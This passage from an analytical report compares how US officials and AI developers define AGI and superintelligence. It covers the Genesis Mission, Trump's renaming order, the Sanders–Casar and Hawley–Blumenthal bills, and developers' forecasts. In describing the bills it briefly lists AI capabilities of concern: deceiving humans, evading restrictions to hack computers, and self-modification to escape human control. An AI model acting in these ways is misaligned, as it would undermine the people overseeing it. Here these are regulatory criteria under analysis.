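5. With what probability? Neither gave a number. The staff wrote "could", and Sanders feared the truth was worse. Sacks said in June 2025 that he personally didn't think there would be a giant wave of unemployment, which is more modest than calling job loss a hoax.
6. On whose evidence? Sanders's staff used a chatbot's ratings, along with forecasts by executives and what companies had told their investors. Sacks used test scores, recent product releases and later Vanguard's data. He is a technology investor, and his firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. He knew the industry well, but he also came from it.

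## The Genesis Mission: AI that speeds up science

David Sacks thought AGI was overhyped, but as special adviser for AI and crypto he had a small part in one of the Trump administration's most ambitious plans for AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order the president signed on 24 November 2025, required him and other officials to bring in outside partners.

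The order puts the Department of Energy in charge and requires it to connect its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in a single platform. Researchers can use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and build agents that test hypotheses. Like the US–China commission a year earlier, the White House compared its plan to the Manhattan Project, but the aim was to "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery", not to build AGI.

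### Double what?

The order doesn't specify how large the acceleration should be. It promises to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research, which could mean by 1.1 or by 100. The Department of Energy's press release from the same day, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), gives a number, promising to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade".

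Officials have repeated the target many times, with small changes. In June 2026, Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, applied it to "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the target as doubling the productivity and impact of research spending. These measures can give different results. If a laboratory buys an AI system that doubles both its results and its costs, it gets twice as much from each scientist but no more from each dollar.

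"Impact" is even harder to interpret. If a country produced twice as many results and each mattered twice as much, their total impact would be four times as large, and it isn't clear whether officials mean that.

No version of the target has a unit or a starting figure. Papers are easy to count, but AI could help scientists write twice as many without learning anything more. The order requires the energy secretary to report to the president every year, starting by 24 November 2026, on the platform, its users, its partnerships and its research results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". A list of advances would be useful, but showing that productivity has doubled would also require a comparison with what the same money and people produced before. The order doesn't require the department to publish the report.

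Some of the mission's smaller goals are much easier to check. Gil told Axios that he wanted quantum computers that aren't error-prone by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, praises a nuclear challenge that aims to build reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. IFP wanted more targets like that and fewer than the mission's 26 challenges, since the Manhattan Project had one goal. By August the list had grown to 33, according to TIME's *Darío Gil* (2026).

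Even if American research becomes twice as productive, it will be hard to tell how much the mission contributed. It has just over $5 billion in federal commitments, while the country spends about $1 trillion a year on research, two-thirds of it in the private sector. A fair estimate would also subtract what the mission's money would have achieved elsewhere. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

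### A large claim without the word

The term AGI doesn't appear in the order or the press release. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, didn't use it either when he told the policy newsletter Statecraft in October 2025 that AI would be "probably the greatest unlock for science in the history of the world". When the interviewer asked what he would say to people who worry about where AI is heading, he talked about foreign competitors and exports of American technology.

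Kratsios also defines the race differently from the US–China commission. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), he said winning it means "adoption, adoption, adoption". The United States could win that race without anyone building AGI.

WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* reported that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said in February 2025 that AI would "change our world in the next several years". In May 2026 he conceded that AI would disrupt the job market but expected "massively larger" benefits, according to The National's *AI will be 'disruptive' but promises larger positives, US energy secretary says* (2026). He and Kratsios may have discussed AGI on other occasions, but their case for Genesis doesn't depend on it.

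Their claims are still very large. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, while output per hour in American businesses has been growing by roughly 2%. If the country succeeded, it would gain the equivalent of another trillion dollars' worth of research every year. Kratsios's claim is even larger, because AI would have to do more for science than the microscope or the computer did. Anyone who searched officials' speeches for "AGI" to learn what the government expects from AI would miss these claims.

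Gil probably talks about science instead of AGI partly for political reasons. He told the audience in June that the industry "has not done a wonderful job telling the AI story" and that the story should return to the problems people want to solve. An official who predicts AGI has to explain what will happen to everyone's job, and predicting fusion power mostly avoids that question.

Gil is also sceptical of some AGI forecasts. In the Scientific American interview *Darío Gil*, he advised young scientists to ignore the "AI luminaries and prognosticators" who say their expertise will become obsolete. This is slightly awkward because his mission's partners include Amodei's company, Anthropic.

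The executive branch has since renamed AI "Super Intelligence (SI)", though the mission's target hasn't changed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (October 2026) uses the new name even for software that maps underground reservoirs for geothermal power.

### A hundredfold and twofold

In February 2026 Gil said that research would become a hundred times faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reported that he expected AI to carry out the whole scientific method, from forming hypotheses to analyzing results. The target of doubling research productivity seems strangely modest compared with this prediction.

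Both numbers can be right, because AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose a team needs 100 weeks to develop a new battery material. It spends 50 weeks on reading, simulation and analysis at computers, and 50 weeks making and testing samples in the laboratory. If AI does the computer work a hundred times faster, that work takes half a week. The laboratory work still takes 50 weeks, so the whole project takes 50.5 weeks, which is about twice as fast.

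Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. With *k* = 100:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole project |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 4.8 times faster |
| 90% | 9.2 times faster |
| 99% | 50 times faster |

The pace of a field depends mostly on its slowest steps. The order seems to account for this, since it also calls for a review of robotic laboratories that AI could direct. Robots can make samples at night, but researchers still have to wait for a crop to ripen or to see whether a patient's cancer returns. IFP adds that some fields lack the data or instruments that AI would need.

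People who say that AI will speed up science may therefore mean any of these:

- **AI makes an important discovery.** One result is enough, even if people chose the problem and AI never does anything like it again.
- **AI automates the research process.** It picks a question, forms a hypothesis, tests it and checks the answer without a scientist's help. Gil told Scientific American that the national laboratories are already demonstrating systems that do much of this in a loop. The mission's own website, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, nevertheless describes it as "AI for discovery, not automation".
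- **AI raises the pace of a field.** The field learns more each year from the same money and people. This is what the Genesis target is about.

Gil's favourite example, AlphaFold, shows that speeding up one scientific task can be very different from speeding up a whole field. Scientists around the world worked out the shapes of roughly 200,000 proteins in 50 years of experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system trained on those results, and similar systems raised the number to more than 200 million within a few years. The number of protein structures grew a thousandfold, but biology as a whole has not become a thousand times faster, and medicine is not producing a thousand times as many drugs.

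AlphaFold also can only predict the structures of molecules. Enough narrow tools like it might double the productivity of research without any of them being close to AGI. Conversely, a company might build a system that meets Buchanan's definition of AGI, and research output might still take years to double because laboratories and clinical trials couldn't keep up. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI to prove its value first in science. He may well be right, but faster science is poor evidence that AGI exists.

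### What happened in 2026

AI has made important discoveries. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that a blow-up can happen without an outside force. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved that month with the help of AI.

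It is less clear how much of the research AI did by itself. People chose these problems, which had been famous for generations. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about the unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied one of the main ideas. Even so, 88 hours of work by agents is much closer to automated research than anything AI could do in mathematics two years earlier.

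Mathematics has probably sped up as well. At a Genesis event in July, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed how AI was helping to solve decades-old problems in weeks. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because all of the work can be done on a computer. Mathematicians don't have to grow anything or wait for chemicals to arrive, and software can check their proofs. In terms of the table, AI can speed up nearly 100% of the work.

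Most science is not like this, and the best evidence on it so far suggests a much smaller effect. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. That would let them do 40 hours of work in about 33, making them roughly a fifth more productive. To double their productivity, AI would have to save them 20 hours a week.

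A fifth would still be a good start, equal to nearly three years' progress towards the Genesis target at 7% a year. But saving hours does not necessarily produce more results. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

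Science can speed up even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that used to have ten ideas a year and test all ten might now have twenty and test twelve, leaving eight untested. Its output would have risen by 20% while its supply of ideas doubled, and an official who looked only at the ideas would think the target had already been met.

The scientists surveyed were estimating their own savings, which people are often bad at. Google and Google DeepMind, which carried out the study with researchers at MIT, sell AI, so they had a reason to overstate those savings. They had little reason to exaggerate the backlogs, so that finding is probably more trustworthy.

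In 2026, AI made discoveries that the best human experts had tried and failed to make, so in that sense it can accelerate science. There is no sign yet that science as a whole produces twice as much for the same effort, and a one-year-old programme shouldn't be expected to have achieved that.

AI research itself may be the field to watch most closely, since faster progress there could speed up all the others. Much of the work, as in mathematics, is done on computers. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in AI's abilities. They suggest that governments rethink any plans that assume slow progress once AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

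### The six questions

1. What must the system be able to do, or to cause? Double the productivity and impact of American research. This sounds exact, but without a unit or a starting figure, a future energy secretary could probably find some measure that had doubled and another that hadn't.
2. Which people is it measured against? None. The comparison is between American science in the future and American science now. A fairer one would be with science in 2035 if the mission had never existed, but nobody can observe that.
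3. Which stage does the claim concern? Transformation, since the target is about effects on the whole research system. The order's own deadlines concern earlier steps, such as trying to demonstrate a first working version of the platform within 270 days.
4. By what date? November 2035, if the decade began when the mission did. Gil was still saying "within a decade" in June 2026, so the deadline may move.
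5. With what probability? Officials gave none. The press release says the mission "will" double productivity, while Gil more cautiously told his audience in June that "we seek to". In August he told TIME there was "so much evidence that this is going to work".
6. On whose evidence? Mostly examples of success, such as AlphaFold and the demonstrations at the July event. They are good evidence that AI can speed up particular pieces of research enormously. They are weak evidence about the average, because officials naturally don't invite scientists on stage to describe the projects that AI didn't help.

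## Donald Trump's order and the Sanders–Casar bill: two uses of "superintelligence"

On 23 September 2026 Senator Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Six days later President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" as its name for AI. The order applies the term to the AI that federal agencies now promote on their websites, whereas the bill applies it to something different, which Sanders wants to imprison people for making. Neither text uses the word as Bostrom did, to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

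### A new name for all AI

Trump's order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), requires departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". It defines the new term as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing law (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set.

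A spam filter predicts whether a message is junk, so it is AI under the law and Super Intelligence under the order. The same is true of software that recommends films. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so an agency that uses the new name is not making a forecast.

The order applies to letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that isn't a statute. Dickey, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies only as far as the law permits, leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged, and doesn't require agencies to rewrite old regulations or contracts. A president can't reword an act of Congress, so the Pentagon committee that Congress created in Section 1535 is still legally the *Artificial Intelligence* Futures Steering Committee.

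The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress and to consider whether the new term should replace AI in existing laws. This assignment could matter more than the renaming. A legal definition with a threshold would exclude much of what agencies now call Super Intelligence, including the Energy Department's geothermal software, while one without a threshold would leave Congress needing a different word for machines that surpass people.

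Dickey expects organisations to struggle with two vocabularies that refer to the same systems only in some settings. If a federal agency asked a hospital whether it uses super intelligence, an administrator thinking of machines that outwit humanity would answer no. But if the hospital has software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, the correct answer under the order's definition is yes.

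By December officials had mostly complied, according to Giella, but many pages mixed the terms. The State Department described Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but then used "AI" four times further down. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government did.

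### The reasons for the name

Trump's reason was that "artificial" "makes it sound fake", as he told the UN General Assembly a week before he signed the order. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order cites no other consultation. The White House added in a fact sheet that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

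The order gives a reason that sounds more like a claim about ability. It describes today's technology as far beyond what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used, and as "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". This history is doubtful, because John McCarthy introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and he and his colleagues hoped that machines would eventually simulate every feature of intelligence. Today's best models are arguably only now getting close to that. The order also says that AI amplifies "human ingenuity", which is a much weaker claim than saying that AI surpasses it.

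Trump has gone further than his order and seems to regard the name as a description of what AI can do, not only as better marketing. On 4 December he called "super intelligence" a "much more accurate term" and added that "sometimes it might be too super". At the UN he had said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This is plausible for Bostrom's kind of superintelligence, since a country with machines much smarter than any human might well dominate its rivals. It is much less plausible for everything the order covers, which includes tools such as spam filters that would not give a country that kind of power.

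Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord on SI. Stanciuc found the signatures of six executives on the pages that Trump posted online: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia).

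These signatures are poor evidence that the six think superintelligence exists. Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently warned that it is coming soon and doubted that people could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The White House, by contrast, has started a competition to help children explore superintelligence.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests an interest in national security, but the name doesn't show what the group will work on. Under the order's definition, its work could range from automated cyberattacks to software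 that looks for errors in tax returns.

### What the bill would forbid

The sponsors' summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system that met either definition would count:

- **Ability.** The system can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or someone could easily modify it so that it can.
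- **Danger.** The system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty". People could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Senator Bernie Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before releasing an advanced system.

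The definition based on ability sets a much lower threshold than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Senator Rounds's 2025 bill used nearly the same words to define AGI: AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across *most* cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar require only "a broad range", which could be fewer than most. A system could therefore count as superintelligence under their summary before it counted as AGI under Rounds's bill.

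The sponsors have not described the threshold consistently. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in an Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quoted Sanders's office as describing systems that "surpass" human intelligence. A machine that did legal, medical and accounting work exactly as well as the professionals would match them without surpassing them, so under a criminal law the choice of word could decide whether its developer went to prison.

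Sanders probably has the higher threshold in mind. He told the Associated Press that he was worried about a superintelligence that becomes "smarter than human beings" and acts outside human control.

The bill would also ban many systems that fall short of superintelligence. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The ban would apply even if a company used the system only internally. The bill lists six of these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe several of them, including the capacity to:

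- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

### Whether it would ban today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. The magazine relies mainly on the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". The bill lists both abilities as precursor traits, and one such trait is enough to make a system illegal.

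A defender of the bill could reply that a court would apply the text of the law and ignore the press release. The text refers to automating "the process" of AI research. If that means the whole process, from choosing a question to deciding what to build next, a model that writes code and runs experiments for human researchers might not qualify.

But the trait also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that whether this counts as "greatly" is debatable. Most people would probably say that doubling the speed of anything does. The defender would still have to account for hacking, at which Claude Mythos already rivals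 the best human experts.

Casar responded, according to Roll Call, that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The hospital could presumably keep its appointment software, but his response doesn't address Reason's argument, which is about the most advanced models.

According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model once it had removed the forbidden ones. This might work for knowledge of biological weapons, but it would be much harder for AI research, which consists largely of programming, one of the main things people pay for AI to do.

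The sponsors could also accept Reason's conclusion. Sanders has called for an immediate global pause on advanced AI, so he may well want the law to cover today's best models. If so, Reason has described the bill correctly but hasn't shown that it is a bad one. The debate should then be about whether today's models are too dangerous to keep, but the bill's title draws attention to machines that don't exist yet.

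This could mislead the bill's supporters as well as its critics. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", which sounds like a remark about the future. Someone could share that worry and still not want the government to ban a model they already use. Gary Marcus, who had doubted Buchanan's forecast, has a similar objection. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says the United States needs an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban.

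The bill had little chance in the current Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in January. In November Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. That would avoid the word "superintelligence", but the sponsors would have to define "recursive self-improvement", which, according to Reason, appears only once in the present bill, without a definition. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write much of the code for its successors, so a ban would have to specify how much of the work people must still do.

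### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter definition of superintelligence on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Trump signed his order. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines it as a system that can work on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that let it escape human control.

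"Most domains" is more demanding than "a broad range", and a system that answers questions very well but can't work alone wouldn't count. By contrast, the Sanders–Casar bill would ban any system that could modify itself, however limited it was otherwise.

Hawley and Blumenthal also wanted the definition, but for a different purpose. Their bill would set up a government programme to test advanced AI, partly to help Congress judge whether such systems could reach superintelligence, according to the copy of the text on Congress.wiki. A loose definition does less harm in testing than in criminal law, because officials who test a model that turns out to be nowhere near superintelligence waste some of the company's time, while a prosecutor who makes the same mistake may put someone in prison.

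American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and defence lawyers could easily argue that "match human performance" is too unclear. Using the Google exam of easy questions, a prosecutor could cite a model's score on a single try as proof that it matched people, while the defence could cite its lower score for consistency as proof that it didn't.

Another problem is that a company often can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training, when it has already developed the model. *Reason* points out that the penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers could therefore commit a crime by taking a known risk, even if they hoped the model would stay below the threshold.

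### One model, six tests

OpenAI released a model called Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar first announced their bill. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that it could qualify as AGI, according to Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Whether it also qualifies as superintelligence depends on the text:

| Text | What a system needs | Does Astra qualify? |
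| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order | To be AI | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar summary, definition by ability | To match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks | Probably |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as the Associated Press described it | To exceed human cognitive ability | Unclear |
| Sanders–Casar bill, precursor traits | One trait from the list | Probably, which would make it illegal without making it superintelligence |
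| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | To match or exceed people across most domains, work alone for long periods and perhaps modify itself to escape control | Doubtful |
| Bostrom | To be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field | No |

Astra meets the order's definition for the same reason that a spam filter does.

Under the Sanders–Casar summary, whether Astra qualifies depends on whom it has to match. The best models now equal or beat a typical person at programming, mathematics, translation, summarising documents and many other tasks, which most people would call a broad range. If Brockman is right about AGI, Astra almost certainly qualifies. He presumably meant to praise his company's product, but under the bill his remark would come close to admitting a violation. Such a law would stop companies from boasting about AGI, which would make their public statements even less useful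 as evidence.

"Exceed" is harder to judge. Astra surely knows more law than a typical person, but the Google exam showed that even the best models sometimes misread pictures that most people read easily. A court would have to decide whether great strength in some areas makes up for weakness in others.

It is doubtful whether current AI meets the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, mainly because of the definition's third element. AI agents can already work alone for long periods, at least on software. There is little public evidence that any of them could rewrite itself to escape control, but the definition seems to require only that it *may* be able to, which is hard to rule out.

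Astra clearly fails Bostrom's test. Even if it were better than every living mathematician, it would also have to be much better than the best diplomats, novelists and therapists, because the test includes wisdom and social skills.

### When an official says "superintelligence is here"

Three people at a congressional hearing could easily say this sentence and mean three different things. An Energy Department official using the word as the order does would mean that the department uses AI, as it has for decades. Casar, if his bill had become law, would be accusing somebody of a serious crime. A computer scientist using Bostrom's definition would be announcing one of the most important events in history.

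Spelling helps only a little to tell the two uses apart. The order uses two capitalised words, while the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one. But nobody at the hearing could hear the difference, and journalists don't always keep to it. Newsweek's headline on Giella's article, for example, calls Trump's renaming a "superintelligence rebrand".

A good follow-up question is whether superintelligence was also here in 2020. An official using the order's definition should say yes, since spam filters worked well by then. An official who says no must have some threshold in mind, and the next question is what that threshold is.

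The new name also makes it harder to track what the government believes. A researcher who counted the word "superintelligence" on federal websites would find a huge increase after September 2026, even if no official had changed their mind about AI. Officials who want to warn about machines smarter than people have also lost the usual word for them. Under the order, even "AI that surpasses humans" would become "SI that surpasses humans". Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", so his staff have little incentive to use clearer terms.

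Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has promised to keep the meanings separate. He wrote in December that from the following year Congress would use "SI" only for the most advanced language models that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or were "close to" it. That restores a threshold, but he didn't define the high bar, and "close to" is as hard to test as von der Leyen's "approach".

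### The six questions

1. What must the system be able to do? Under Trump's order, no more than any AI can do. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or be able to disempower humanity. A system with a single precursor trait would be illegal without doing either.
2. Which people is it measured against? The order makes no comparison. The bill's sponsors compare AI with "human" performance and don't specify whether they mean a typical person or the best expert. For a model like Astra, that choice could decide the case.
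3. Which stage does the claim concern? The order renames technology that is already in wide use. The bill is about capability, and would apply to a system that had never left the laboratory.
4. By what date? For Trump, the era of Super Intelligence has begun. Sanders and Casar give no date. Sanders wants a pause "before it's too late", which suggests that he expects the danger soon, but a ban could make sense even if superintelligence were twenty years away.
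5. With what probability? Neither text has one. The order doesn't need one, because AI is Super Intelligence by definition. The bill's sponsors don't have to think superintelligence is likely either, since even a small chance of losing control of it could justify a ban.
6. On whose evidence? The public support for Trump's name comes from a poll of his own followers. Sanders appeals to scientists and to the leaders of the AI industry, who he says admit that they can't control what they are building. It is a little odd to see him rely on people his staff call "Big Tech oligarchs". But a warning that could lead to a ban on one's own product is more credible than a boast about it, and some of the same executives signed the document that Trump posted.

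## Comparing officials' claims with each other and with developers' forecasts

The six cases contain eight claims, because Sacks and Sanders disagreed about jobs, and Trump and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill meant different things by "superintelligence". The table leaves out Section 1535, in which Congress asked the Pentagon for a forecast but didn't make one itself. A dash means the speaker didn't answer the question.

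| Claim | Threshold | Comparator | Stage | Date | Probability | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China commission, November 2024 | Beat people at every task | The sharpest minds | Capability | — | — | Hearings, classified briefings |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Something like almost any cognitive task | "A human" | Capability | Probably by January 2029 | "Quite likely" | Research trends, talks with companies |
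| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | "Approach" human reasoning | — | — | 2026 | "We expect" | — (her staff named sources later) |
| Sacks, August 2025 | No "apocalyptic" job loss, no runaway leader | Workers who use AI well | Transformation | — | — | Test scores, product releases |
| Sanders's staff, October 2025 | Replace 97 million jobs | Today's workers | Transformation | About October 2035 | "Could" | A chatbot's ratings of tasks |
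| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Double the productivity and impact of American science | — | Transformation | About November 2035 | "Will" | Success stories |
| Trump's order, September 2026 | Be AI | — | Deployment | Now | — | A poll about the name |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Match or exceed people at "a broad range" of tasks | "Human" | Capability | — | — | Warnings from scientists and executives |

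None of the eight gave a numerical probability. Four used a word such as "could", and the other four used no such qualifier. None named a test for whether their prediction had come true. Sanders's staff came closest, because their prediction was about jobs, which government statisticians can count.

Five of the claims concern what a system can do. Ranked roughly from easiest to hardest to satisfy, they are Trump's order, von der Leyen's remark, the Sanders–Casar bill, Buchanan's forecast and the commission's definition. A system that satisfied the commission's definition would satisfy the other four, but one that satisfied the bill's might still be years away from satisfying the commission's. The claims by Sacks, Sanders's staff and the Genesis Mission concern effects on society, so no list of a system's abilities could show whether they are true.

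Only Sanders's staff and Sacks clearly contradict each other. Buchanan could be right that something like AGI will exist by January 2029, and Sacks could also be right that no single company will own it.

Sanders's staff, who were warning about AI, described a larger economic change than the officials who are promoting it. Their scenario, in which AI replaces 97 million workers in ten years, would nearly triple output per worker if total output didn't fall. The officials promise only that the Genesis Mission will double productivity in research.

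### What the developers forecast

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It gives no date and doesn't specify whether "work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. Including them would make the threshold much harder for software to meet.

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of Astra that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, unlike in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing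 term. A company can announce AGI more freely when no money depends on the announcement.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Even on a single test, a system's score can depend on the software used with it. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out its goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

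Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term AGI, thought the announcements were premature. He told the *Financial Times* that Astra could do impressive things but didn't meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At the time he gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028. In late November he raised this to a provisional 65% for "before 2028", according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

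Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes a test Hassabis has proposed, which he calls the Einstein Test. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test is much harder than his definition suggests, because almost nobody who knew the physics of 1911 could have passed it.

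Hassabis's dates are later than Legg's, although both men help lead the same company's new institute for studying AGI. They don't necessarily disagree. "Minimal" presumably refers to the lowest level of ability that would count as AGI, and a system could reach that level a year or more before it could do the work of Einstein.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter a great deal. He gave no date, though he thought AI could soon do AI research on its own. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) explains superintelligence as AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field, which is close to Bostrom's definition. This explanation comes from the news agency that wrote the article, not from Wang's post.

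| Developer | Forecast | Comparator | Date | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | AGI, which outperforms people at most economically valuable work | "Humans" | — | — |
| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI | — | Now | "I do think we're there" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | 2027 or 2028 at the earliest, possibly much later | — |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, with all human cognitive abilities | The human mind, or Einstein | October 2028 to October 2029 | — |
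| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | — | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Wang, November 2026 | Superintelligence | The best humans | "Arriving" | — |

Developers left fewer gaps than officials did, but Legg is the only person in either table who gave a numerical probability.

### Which officials match a developer

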